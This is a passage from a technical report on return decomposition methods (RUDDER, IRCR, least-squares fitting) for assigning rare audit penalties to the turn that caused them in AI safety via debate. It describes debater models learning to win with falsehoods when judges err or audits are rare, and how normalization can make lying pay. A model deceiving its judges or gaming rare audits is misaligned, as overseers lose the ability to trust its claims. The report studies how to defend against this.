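# Reward redistribution by return decomposition for delayed penalties

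## The problem: one penalty for a whole debate

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a model improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Return decomposition is a technique for handling rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. A second model learns to predict the total reward of a whole run from its steps, and each step then receives as its reward the part of the prediction it accounts for. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues proposed the method in *RUDDER* (2018) and tested it on small artificial tasks and Atari games.

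A similar delay arises in a proposal for making AI systems honest, in which two models debate and falsehoods found in rare audits are penalized. The penalty comes at the end of the debate, but the false claim that caused it may have come several turns earlier.

### Debate and audits

People cannot always tell whether a capable model's answer is right, but they may be able to follow a dispute about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on that hope. Two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In the paper's holiday example, each reply narrows the point the judge has to check. One model recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in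 time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question in each setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) keeps the same aim and calls for a debate game in which honest answers are the equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its strategy.

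In this report, the debater is the model being trained, and the opponent is the model arguing against it. The judge may be a model or a person. A transcript is the full record of one debate, and a turn is one uninterrupted contribution by one side.

Judges make mistakes. In the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings. A debater that trains against such judges can win with falsehoods. A further safeguard is an audit, a randomly triggered check of a finished transcript, for instance by an expert who reads the documents that the debaters cite. If the auditor finds a falsehood, the debater receives a large negative reward, the audit penalty, at the end of the transcript. Audits are rare because they take so much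 human time. Irving and colleagues already expected there to be too little time for humans to judge every debate, and a thorough audit takes longer than a judgement.

### A running example

Suppose the question is whether a road bridge can safely carry 40-tonne lorries.

| Turn | Speaker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debater | Answers yes, and correctly gives the design load as 44 tonnes |
| 2 | Opponent | Answers no, because the steel may have weakened |
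| 3 | Debater | Says that the last inspection found no corrosion, which is false |
| 4 | Opponent | Attacks that claim |
| 5 | Debater | Repeats the claim, and correctly adds that such lorries crossed last year |
| 6 | Opponent | Closes |

A debater receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Auditors check 1% of debates and always find the falsehood if there is one, and the penalty for a failed audit is 100. The expected penalty for a debate with a falsehood is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Since the reward for winning is only 1, a debater can't gain on average by making a false claim. The incentive is sound, but it is difficult to get a model to learn from it.

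### The terms of reinforcement learning

An episode is one complete run of a task, here one debate. Its return is the sum of its rewards, which is 1 for an ordinary win, 0 for an ordinary loss, and −99 for a win followed by a failed audit. The state is the situation in which the model acts, here the question and the transcript so far. The policy is the rule the model uses to choose what to do. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the transcript.

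The Q-value of an action is the expected future reward after taking it in a state and following the current policy afterwards. Suppose that at turn 3 the debater can either make the false claim, which wins 80% of the time, or admit the corrosion and argue that it is minor, which wins 50%. The false claim has a Q-value of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the admission has a Q-value of 0.5. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in that state. If the policy picks each option half the time, the average is 0.15, so the false claim has an advantage of −0.35 and the admission has +0.35. Without audits, the false claim would have an advantage of +0.15, and training would favour it.

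The falsehood is already in the transcript by turn 5, so repeating it leaves the expected penalty at 1. Turn 3 should therefore receive the whole penalty. If auditors sometimes missed a claim that appears only once, the repetition would deserve a share. Deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen or a penalty should weaken is called credit assignment.

Policy-gradient training samples debates from the current policy, then adjusts the model's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, adds up the following term over every token (word or word fragment) that the debater wrote:

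(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return of the debate, b is a baseline such as the average return, and π(a | s) is the probability of token a in state s. The gradient, ∇, is the change of parameters that raises the log-probability fastest. The factor G − b is a crude estimate of the advantage.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains two refinements that are common in language-model training. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to estimate the value of each state, so the advantage can differ at each token. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that network, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean return as the baseline.

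### What rarity does to training

The penalty averages 1, but its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9.95, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin flip between winning and losing. If GRPO samples 16 debates on the bridge question, the chance that auditors check none of them is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. In those groups, the false claim brings extra wins and no penalty, so the update makes it more likely.

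Now suppose eight of the 16 debates end in a win, and one of those eight then fails an audit. The mean return drops to −5.75. The caught debate gets an advantage of −93.25, and the other 15 get +5.75 or +6.75. Some of those 15 may contain the same false claim, and the update strengthens the claim in those debates.

Many versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the outlier but also limits the effect of a larger penalty. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied resource-intensive checks on a fraction of a model's answers to programming and arithmetic puzzles in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They proved that as the penalty on one caught sample in a group of K grows, that sample's advantage approaches −(K − 1)/√K and every other sample's approaches +1/√K. With 16 debates those limits are −3.75 and +0.25, so raising the penalty from 100 to a million would barely change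 the advantages.

In the running example, when an unaudited group has eight wins, this division gives a win about +0.97 and a loss about −0.97, a gap of 1.94. Being caught takes about 4.7 from a winning debater on the same scale, but it happens only once in a hundred debates, so the average penalty is 0.047. On this rough estimate, a false claim benefits the debater on average once it raises the chance of winning by two and a half percentage points. Moving the penalty to the right turn after the division would not fix this.

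Leaving out the division lets rare, large fines produce extreme advantages. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model under random audits with fines, keeping the audit probability times the fine multiplier at 1, as in the bridge example. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 with a multiplier of 50 and audits of 2% of answers, −7.5 with a multiplier of 5 and audits of 20%, and −1.3 without audits. Judges preferred the rarely audited model's answers to the starting model's in 67.2% of comparisons, barely above the 66.6% for training without audits, while frequent, milder audits reached 71.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference in outcome to the variance in advantages, since a few fined samples dominated each update.

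Those were single answers, not debates, but with 1% of debates audited and a penalty of 100, audits are even rarer and penalties even more severe. Anyone who can run twenty times as many audits at a twentieth of the penalty should probably try that before redistribution. Redistribution is worth considering when audits are too expensive for that.

### What delay does to the estimates

Even if every falsehood led to a penalty, it would be hard to trace a penalty at the end of a debate back to one in turn 3. Arjona-Medina and colleagues analysed how delay affects the two standard ways of estimating Q-values.

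Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for one step towards the immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next step. This makes it biased, because errors in the later estimate feed into the earlier one. A reward at the end of an episode at first corrects only the last estimate, and each further episode along the same path carries part of the correction one step back. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the first correction an estimate receives shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between it and the reward. For example, if the steps are the debater's three turns, the estimates start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, then a penalty of 100 produces a first correction of −10 for turn 5, −1 for turn 3 and −0.1 for turn 1.

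Language models act token by token, which makes the problem much worse because turn 3 may end 300 tokens before the debate ends. Eligibility traces, which send a fading share of the reward directly back to earlier steps, do not solve this. If the share fades by 5% per token, about two ten-millionths of the penalty reaches turn 3.

Monte Carlo estimation avoids the chain by averaging the complete returns that followed an action. This is unbiased but has high variance, because the return from an early step includes the randomness of everything after it. At turn 3 the admission is better than the false claim by 0.7, while returns after the false claim have a standard deviation of about 10. It takes roughly 800 debates with the false claim before that difference is two standard errors from zero, and auditors will have read about eight of them. REINFORCE and GRPO both learn from complete returns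 in this way, and PPO usually mixes the two approaches.

### The same weight for every turn

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO gives every token of a sampled response the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count in full. In the caught bridge debate, −93.25 multiplies the gradient for the true design load in turn 1, the false claim in turn 3 and the true remark about last year's lorries in turn 5. Zhang describes the same effect in models that use software tools, where a wrong call at turn 3 and each of the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

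Without the division by the standard deviation, the uniform weight adds noise to the update but does not bias it. The true statement in turn 1 also occurs in debates that escape an audit, where it receives a small push upwards, and over enough debates these pushes cancel the downward ones from failed audits. They fail to cancel only if that opening makes a later falsehood more likely, in which case its lower Q-value is correct. But the cancelling requires many failed audits, and until enough have occurred, the debater may unlearn good openings.

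Harmless text can be penalized for longer when it correlates with failure. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) is about models that call external programs during a task. Failed runs contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, and the total credit for that text was negative in most batches of training data. This can happen even when most runs succeed, and the calls that had worked before the error were penalized too. If debates with falsehoods contained more quotation, training could discourage quotation in the same way.

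### What the auditor's verdict covers

The need for return decomposition depends on what the auditor reports. An auditor who names the false claim has already done the credit assignment. The trainer can apply the −100 to that sentence in turn 3 and leave the rest of the transcript with its reward for winning or losing. The only other decision is whether the repetition in turn 5 should share the penalty.

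*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a similar method for step-by-step reasoning. VPPO uses a model that scores individual steps to find the first incorrect one, then rewards the steps before it and penalises the rest. In the bridge debate, it would not penalise turn 1 but would still penalise the true remark in turn 5. A trainer who knows exactly which claim is at fault does better to penalise only that claim.

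Other verdicts cover only the transcript or the final answer. An engineer might load-test the bridge and discover that "yes" was wrong without reading any of the debate. Current training can have the same limit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had their judge rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning. Sometimes nobody could identify the faulty claim anyway, because dishonest debaters can build arguments whose fatal error is very hard to locate, as Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update*. The trainer then knows that a transcript failed and has to infer from many transcripts which kind of statement goes with failure. Return decomposition is one possible way to infer this.

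Return decomposition might also apply what it learns from audited debates to the other 99%. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the general problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the model sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes. Ignoring the unlabelled episodes generally makes learning very slow. One remedy is to train a predictor on the labelled episodes and use it to estimate the reward of the others. This is still possible when auditors name the false claim, although a classifier trained on the sentences themselves would then be a simpler option. Either way, a model that had learned to recognise such claims could assign turn 3 the expected penalty of 1 in every debate that contains one, instead of 100 in one such debate out of a hundred. The debater's reward would then depend on the predictor's errors instead of on which debates happened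 to be audited.

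## RUDDER: paying each step the change in predicted return

A model that predicts a debate's return should change its prediction when something important happens. RUDDER uses that change as the reward for the step where it occurs. If the predicted return falls sharply at turn 3, turn 3 receives a penalty of the same size, leaving little to assign at the end.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain RUDDER's aim with the example of a watch repairer deciding whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The repairer knows the sale price, but the repair costs come first and the delivery costs come later. If the repairer knows the average delivery cost for that brand, they can add it to each repair bill and average the totals, without tracking each watch's delivery. RUDDER is meant to bring all later consequences forward in this way, so that the immediate reward for an action contains everything needed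 to judge it.

### The algorithm

The trainer first collects finished episodes and trains a return predictor on them. The predictor processes an episode one step at a time and, after each step, estimates the whole episode's return. This is ordinary supervised learning because each finished episode has a known return.

Let g(1), g(2), …, g(T) be the predictions after each of the T steps, and let G be the return that the episode actually received. The redistributed rewards are the differences between consecutive predictions:

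r(1) = g(1), and r(t) = g(t) − g(t − 1) for every later step

The last prediction is seldom exactly right, so there is one more payment at the end, the correction term:

c = G − g(T)

These rewards sum to G because each prediction is added once and subtracted once.

The correction term covers both the predictor's errors and luck. If a fair coin decides the return, even a perfect predictor's final prediction is halfway between the two outcomes, and the correction makes up the difference. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that nobody can tell error and luck apart early in training. In some experiments they spread the correction evenly over all the steps instead of adding it at the end. Whether to keep the correction when audits are rare is discussed later.

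The policy then trains on the redistributed rewards with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning or PPO, and the predictor keeps training on new episodes as the policy changes.

RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence item by item and stores information in memory cells. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a task made up of subtasks, the expected return stays flat most of the time and jumps when the agent completes a subtask. An LSTM suits this pattern because it can leave its memory and its prediction unchanged until a subtask is completed. The theory also covers predictors based on attention, so a debate trainer could use a language model that outputs a predicted return after each turn.

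The predictor looks a lot like the value network in PPO, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues concede that it is a kind of value function. They first tried using an LSTM as a value function, but this failed. Predictions early in an episode are hard to learn because so much can still happen. Predictions at the end are easier, but the network can only get them right by storing the event that affected the return. Once it learns to do this, its prediction changes when the event occurs. In one of their tasks, the differences between predictions were good enough to solve the problem while the early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as value estimates.

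### A favourable case

We can see where the penalty might go in the bridge debate by ignoring the reward for winning and assuming that the trainer fits the predictor only to audited debates. The return is then −100 if the audit finds a falsehood and 0 otherwise, so the predicted return is −100 times the predicted chance of a failed audit.

| Turn | What happens | Predicted chance of a failed audit | Redistributed reward |
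|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debater correctly gives the design load | 5% | −5 |
| 2 | Opponent says the steel may have weakened | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | Debater falsely says the inspection found no corrosion | 65% | −60 |
| 4 | Opponent attacks that claim | 90% | −25 |
| 5 | Debater repeats the claim and adds a true remark | 95% | −5 |
| 6 | Opponent closes | 95% | 0 |
| End | Audit finds the falsehood | | −5 (correction) |

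The total is still −100, but RUDDER assigns −5, −60 and −5 to the debater's three turns, whereas uniform credit would assign −100 to each.

Every opening receives the same −5 at turn 1, because the base rate of failure in audited debates is about 5% regardless of how the debater opens. Subtracting a baseline removes it. The −5 at turn 5 applies to both the repeated claim and the true remark about last year's lorries, because the predictor gives only one number per turn. Predicting the return after every sentence could separate the two.

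This case is favourable to RUDDER because the predicted return drops as soon as the false claim appears. That is plausible if audits have often failed after similar claims about inspections, or if the predictor's input includes the inspection report. If the prediction dropped only after the opponent's attack, most of the penalty would fall on turn 4.

### When a redistribution is optimal

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every action, the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero. The Q-value of an action then equals its expected immediate reward, so it can be estimated by averaging immediate rewards.

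They prove that, for a given policy, this happens exactly when the expected reward at each step equals the change in the original Q-value:

E[r(t)] = Q(s(t), a(t)) − Q(s(t − 1), a(t − 1))

Here Q is the Q-value under the original, delayed reward, and s(t) and a(t) are the state and action at step t.

If the rewards are these differences, the sum of all future rewards is the Q-value at the last step minus the current Q-value. Both are expectations of the same final return, so they are equal on average and the expected sum is zero. Conversely, if expected future rewards are always zero, the expected return at any point is just what the learner has already received. This running total must therefore equal the current Q-value, so each new reward must be the change in the Q-value.

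With the win reward included, the Q-values at turn 3 were −0.2 for the false claim and 0.5 for the admission, with an average of 0.15. If the opponent always writes the same turn 2, the Q-value of turn 1 is also 0.15. An optimal redistribution therefore assigns a reward of −0.35 to the false claim and +0.35 to the admission, which are their advantages.

In general, the advantages stay the same because the amount subtracted, the previous Q-value, does not depend on what the debater does next. Subtracting it shifts the value of every option at turn 3 equally, so the differences between them do not change. In the theorem, the new Q-value is the old one minus an offset that depends only on the state, and the offset cancels when one subtracts the average over actions to get the advantage.

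The same reasoning applies to the −25 in the table, which belongs to a turn the opponent wrote. In RUDDER, a step consists of a state and the learner's action, so the opponent's turn 4 is part of the state in which the debater writes turn 5. Strictly, turn 5 receives −30, which includes the −25 from turn 4. Nothing the debater writes in turn 5 can change that −25, and a baseline for that particular state removes it. An average over a group of whole debates, as in GRPO, does not remove it, so a trainer without a value network should leave the opponent's −25 out of turn 5's reward.

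If 65% is a well-calibrated estimate, the opponent's reply will raise it in some debates and lower it in others, and the changes will average out to zero. So the −25 doesn't mean that turn 3 is penalized too little on average, either.

A redistribution is optimal only for the policy that produced it. In a debate, the Q-values also depend on the opponent, so the predictor can go out of date even if the debater's policy doesn't change.

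### Why the best policy stays the same

Two versions of a task are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the returns also match episode by episode. The correction term ensures the strict form, and from there it takes four steps to show that the best policy stays the same:

1. Redistribution changes neither the policy nor the way the environment responds, so each possible episode is as likely as before.
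2. The rewards in each episode still add up to G.
3. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the probability of the episode times its return. Both factors are unchanged, so the expected return is too.
4. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy is still the best.

This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate. If it output random numbers, it would assign pointless rewards and penalties throughout the debate, but the correction would still bring the total to G. The proof does require that the trainer not discount later rewards. With discounting, moving a penalty from the end to turn 3 would make it heavier.

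Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove the result for one learner in a fixed environment, but the argument also holds for two learners. The debater's and opponent's strategies together determine the probability of every transcript, and redistribution doesn't change any transcript's total reward. Every pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoff as before, so the equilibria don't change.

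Redistribution therefore cannot deter a false claim if the penalty is too small or audits are too rare. If auditors checked 0.2% of bridge debates instead of 1%, the expected penalty would be 0.2. The false claim would then be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, against 0.5 for the admission, and a perfect redistribution would help the debater learn to lie sooner.

Return equivalence also does not guarantee that training finds the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered it difficult to prove that training will do so, because it can settle on a stable but inferior policy. Patil and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Holzleitner and colleagues that RUDDER's learning methods converge under common assumptions.

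According to the *RUDDER poster*, reward redistribution is not potential-based reward shaping, an older technique with a similar guarantee. RUDDER replaces the original reward, while shaping keeps it at the end of the episode and adds extra rewards that cancel out over the episode. With shaping, the learner still has to trace the original reward back to its cause.

### A turn's own reward or everything after it

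The guarantee concerns totals, so a training algorithm that uses only totals gains nothing from redistribution. The usual form of GRPO uses only the return of each whole debate, so its updates would be the same with or without redistributed rewards.

Other algorithms credit an action with its own reward and all later ones. From step t onwards, the redistributed rewards and the correction add up to G − g(t − 1), the actual return minus the prediction just before that step. In the table above, this is −100 for turn 1, −95 for turn 3 and −10 for turn 5. For these algorithms, redistribution therefore works as a baseline that changes during the debate. It removes most of the penalty from turn 5 but none from turn 1, even though the design load given there was accurate.

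To spare turn 1 as well, the trainer has to credit each turn with only its own reward, which gives −5, −60 and −5. The policy-gradient version of RUDDER does this, which removes the randomness of later events but makes the trainer dependent on the predictor. If the redistribution is not optimal, a turn's own reward can favour the wrong action. Return equivalence does not prevent this, because the algorithm never adds up the rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that learning works even with non-optimal redistributions, since the optimal policies do not change. That is true of a learner that maximises the total reward, but it is less reassuring for one that uses each reward separately.

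One remedy is to estimate the expected future rewards separately and move them back to the step where they first become predictable. PPO allows a compromise in which each action also receives a share of each later reward, and the share shrinks the longer the reward is delayed.

### Explaining away

An accurate predictor can still assign the penalty to the wrong step. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, a state contains everything that matters for the future. The last state of an episode therefore contains information about all the important events, and a predictor can predict the return from that state without learning which earlier action caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. It is acute in a debate, where the last state is the whole transcript. If the opponent's closing turn revisits the dispute about corrosion, a predictor can predict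 the final return correctly from that turn alone.

RUDDER gives the predictor the changes between states instead of the states themselves. For example, an agent may need to pick up a key in order to open a door later. Every state after the pickup includes the key, but the difference between consecutive states includes it only at the step where the agent picks it up. To predict the return from these differences, the network must store the pickup in memory, and its prediction changes when the pickup happens.

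The method assumes that the differences it takes as input are statistically independent, so that no later difference carries information about an earlier one. In a debate, the obvious equivalent of a difference is each new turn by itself, but debate turns constantly violate this assumption. For example, turn 4 may quote turn 3 to attack it, and turn 5 may repeat it.

A second measure, which may help more, is to also train the predictor on its errors at every earlier step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave these errors some weight in their Atari experiments, though they trained mainly on the error of the last prediction. A predictor that becomes accurate at turn 3 then has a lower loss than one that becomes accurate at turn 6. The measure only works if turn 3 contains something that marks the claim as false.

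### Why differences and not other attributions

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two other ways to divide a prediction among the steps of an episode, both developed to explain the outputs of neural networks. Integrated gradients gradually changes a neutral input into the real one and adds up the effect of each part of the input along the way. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, giving each unit a share according to its contribution.

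Integrated gradients and relevance propagation both analyse the finished episode, so the reward for turn 3 can depend on turns 4 to 6. This is the main reason RUDDER prefers prediction differences, which depend only on the transcript up to the turn being rewarded. With integrated gradients, the reward for an early step varies with everything that follows and can have higher variance than in the original task. Relevance propagation keeps the full variance of the return if it divides up the actual return. If it divides up the prediction instead, the correction term absorbs that variance, but the shares still depend on later steps, which adds variance.

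Two consecutive predictions contain nearly the same estimate of the rest of the episode, so subtracting one from the other also cancels most of the error in that estimate.

A simpler approach is to blank out one input and measure how much the prediction changes. This fails when inputs are redundant, as they are in the bridge debate. The false claim appears in both turn 3 and turn 5, so if the trainer deletes either turn, the claim remains in the other. The prediction barely changes, and neither turn gets much of the blame. Integrated gradients and relevance propagation can detect redundant causes. Prediction differences assign the blame to the first occurrence, which is correct here because the auditors would have caught the claim even without the repetition.

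A drawback of prediction differences is that they don't use hindsight. In a debate, the opponent's attack may reveal what was wrong with turn 3, but prediction differences leave the resulting −25 at turn 4, where the evidence appeared. A method that reads the whole transcript could in principle assign it to turn 3.

### The three artificial tasks

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks in which they could vary the delay. They ran each method 100 times per delay and counted the episodes it needed to learn the task.

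In Grid World, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode, and an agent that has visited it then receives a reward of 1,000 with probability one half. Each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward, so the immediate rewards favor running away at once. RUDDER learned faster than Q-learning, Monte Carlo estimation and Monte Carlo tree search at every delay tested.

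The Choice is closer to the audit problem. Only the first action matters, and it selects one of two branches. The agent then moves at random through states that add to or subtract from a single final reward. These random amounts average zero, and one branch is better only because it includes a fixed bonus. The learner has to detect the effect of one early decision despite a lot of unrelated noise.

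In Trace-Back, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Starting with up and then right gives an immediate reward of -50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves have no effect. The experiments on this task also included several forms of reward shaping.

| Task and method | Episodes at the shorter delay | Episodes at the longer delay |
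|---|---|---|
| The Choice (delays of 10 and 35 steps) | | |
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 66,141 | 383,422 |
| Trace-Back (delays of 6 and 20 steps) | | |
| RUDDER | 996 | 1,049 |
| Best form of reward shaping | 4,036 | 35,852 |
| Q-learning with eligibility traces | 14,720 | 186,874 |

The paper's most impressive result is that RUDDER's learning time barely depended on the delay. But describing the speed-ups as exponential seems too strong. In The Choice, Monte Carlo's learning time grew 4.6-fold while the delay grew 3.5-fold, which is much closer to linear than exponential.

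Monte Carlo is the most relevant comparison for a debate trainer, since REINFORCE and GRPO both learn from complete returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left it out of Trace-Back because that task measures how fast a method passes reward information back to earlier steps, which Monte Carlo does not do. They note that it can still solve the task very quickly. In The Choice, RUDDER needed about a thirteenth as many episodes as Monte Carlo at a delay of 35. It still needed thousands of episodes to learn a single decision between two options, and each episode came with a return. At an audit rate of 1%, it would take 385,000 debates to collect 3,850 audited ones.

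### Atari

In the larger test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, using 200 million frames per game and three random seeds. They had tuned the settings for plain PPO, which if anything favoured it.

They stored up to 128 stretches of play for training the predictor and gave priority to those with large prediction errors or unusual returns, so that the predictor kept training on rare outcomes. They also mixed the advantages from the original and the redistributed rewards according to the predictor's accuracy. If its final prediction was off by at least a fifth of the maximum error, the redistributed rewards had no influence.

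PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23. The margin in final scores is not large, since a fair coin gives at least 29 heads in 52 tosses about a quarter of the time.

The gains were much clearer in four games singled out for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Bowling the points arrive only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after it starts, and RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Seaquest it rewarded surfacing to refill the submarine's oxygen, an action that earns no points in the game.

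Some of the losses were just as large. The final score fell from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the predictor, which learned too slowly in Breakout, suffered from explaining away in Double Dunk, produced spurious rewards in Hero and overfitted to the first levels in Qbert.

### Limits

RUDDER may not help when rewards come promptly, because training the predictor takes extra time. LSTMs also perform poorly on very long sequences. In the Atari experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues cut the games into pieces of about 500 frames, and RUDDER could not redistribute reward from one piece to another. A debate trainer can avoid much of this problem by making one prediction per turn instead of one per token.

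Spurious rewards are harder to avoid. When the predicted return changes but the true expected return does not, RUDDER rewards or penalizes the model for whatever it did at that step. With an audit penalty of 100, a spurious rise of two percentage points in the predicted chance of failure gives a turn a penalty of 2, which is twice the size of the reward for winning the debate.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that LSTMs are less prone to this than networks that make a fresh prediction from each state. An LSTM learns to change its memory only on strong evidence that the expected return has changed, and its errors at neighbouring steps tend to be similar and to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. It is unclear how far this argument applies to a language model that lacks an LSTM's memory cells.

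An LSTM also needs many examples before it generalises to new sequences, as Patil and colleagues note, and an audit programme may produce only a handful of failures. Some later methods do not predict the return at every step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) starts its overview with *RUDDER*, then describes methods that fit a reward for each step directly, so that the rewards add up to the return, and methods that give every step an equal share.

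## Averaging and additive models: IRCR and randomized return decomposition

The simplest alternative to predicting the return at every step is to average past returns. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, reward each action with the average return of the past episodes that contain it. They call this iterative relative credit refinement, or IRCR. It needs no return predictor, which is useful when there are few audits to train one on.

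### Paying each step its average

IRCR replaces the reward for action a in state s with

r(s, a) = the average of (G − G_min) / (G_max − G_min) over all past episodes that contain a in s

Here G_min and G_max are the lowest and highest returns so far. This min-max normalization puts every reward between 0 and 1.

Each episode contributes the same credit to all of its steps, so steps differ in credit only because episodes overlap. In a small example from the paper, an agent chooses between two actions twice. One combination gives a return of 3 and the other three give 1 each. If past episodes cover the four combinations equally, each action in the best combination averages 2 before normalization, and the other actions average 1. If the agent comes to choose the best combination 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the average for each of its two actions rises to 2.75.

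For small tasks, Gangwani and colleagues combine IRCR with Q-learning and keep a list of returns for every pair of state and action:

1. At each step, the agent acts and receives the normalized average of the list for that pair, or 0 if the list is empty.
2. It updates its Q-value with this reward in the usual way.
3. At the end of the episode, it adds the return to the list of every pair it visited and updates G_min and G_max.

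In large state spaces the same pair rarely occurs twice, so the lists are of little use. The version for these spaces stores each step in memory with its episode's return, and uses that single return, normalized, as the step's reward. The Q-network then has to do the averaging by giving similar values to similar steps.

### Results with delayed rewards

Gangwani and colleagues tested this version on robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They gave the total reward at the end of each episode instead of a reward at each step. With the delayed reward, the standard algorithm TD3 scored 235 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and −123 on Half-Cheetah, a running robot. With IRCR it scored 2,981 and 6,844. Another standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), did little better than TD3 with the delayed reward, even when it used ten-step returns to pass the reward back faster.

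They also tested teams of simulated rovers that share a reward when enough of them reach a point of interest together. The required number ranged from one to four. TD3 with IRCR learned faster and reached more of the points than TD3 with the original rewards.

These results show that crude credit assignment can be enough when every episode ends with an informative return. Gangwani and colleagues distinguish this setting from tasks in which most episodes return nothing. When 1% of debates are audited, the penalty is much closer to those tasks.

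IRCR also lacks RUDDER's guarantee about the best policy. Gangwani and colleagues offer only a qualitative argument that it converges, and they concede that past behaviour can make the averages misleading. If past debaters usually admitted the corrosion and then invented something else, the admission would have a low average, even though a better debater could follow it with the truth.

### What a large penalty does to the scale

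Min-max normalization turns the bridge example's returns of 1, 0 and −99 into 1, 0.99 and 0, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks from 1 to 0.01.

The debater's options keep the same ranking. At turn 3, the false claim's average return of −0.2 becomes 0.988, and the admission's 0.5 becomes 0.995. But the difference is only 0.007, and a small error in the Q-value network could easily hide it.

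The change is also abrupt. Until the first failed audit, a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1. That audit raises every loss in memory to 0.99, and the network has to relearn its estimates. A trainer can avoid this by redistributing only the audit penalty, on a fixed scale, and leaving the reward for winning as it is.

### Turns that never recur

The exact text of a turn almost never recurs, especially after an identical transcript. Each turn's average therefore covers only one debate, so IRCR gives the true opening in turn 1 the same reward as the false claim in turn 3.

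Some learners make this worse by crediting each action with all later rewards as well as its own. The debater receives about 1 at each of its three turns in an unaudited win, and 0 at each turn in the caught debate. Its credit in the caught debate is therefore lower by about 3 at turn 1, 2 at turn 3 and 1 at turn 5. The true opening receives the largest penalty unless the learner subtracts a separate baseline for each turn and rescales the result.

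If the state is the whole transcript so far, the average return after a turn is a Monte Carlo estimate of its Q-value under the past policies. Even with exact repetition, separating the false claim from the admission would still take about 800 debates.

IRCR can distinguish between turns only if a network generalizes across similar claims. For instance, the network might learn that debates with unsupported statements about inspections often fail audits, regardless of which bridge is being debated. This would let the average draw on many debates, but the network would also associate failed audits with harmless text that tends to accompany falsehoods.

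Suppose debaters who make false claims also tend to close with a confident summary of their case, which is harmless in itself. Auditors check 100 debates, and the return includes only the audit penalty:

| The debate contains | Number of debates | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim and a confident summary | 4 | −100 |
| A false claim only | 1 | −100 |
| A confident summary only | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 91 | 0 |

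The average return is −100 for debates with a false claim and −50 for debates with a confident summary. Averaging therefore penalizes the summary half as much as the false claim, although the summary never caused a failed audit.

### Fitting the return as a sum

Least-squares return decomposition avoids this by estimating the contributions of all steps together. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed it for tasks where the learner sees only the sum of an episode's rewards. One of their examples is a self-driving car, where a person could feasibly score a whole drive but would find it tedious to score every moment.

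The method looks for a reward function r that minimizes

the sum over episodes of (G − Σ r(s(t), a(t)))²

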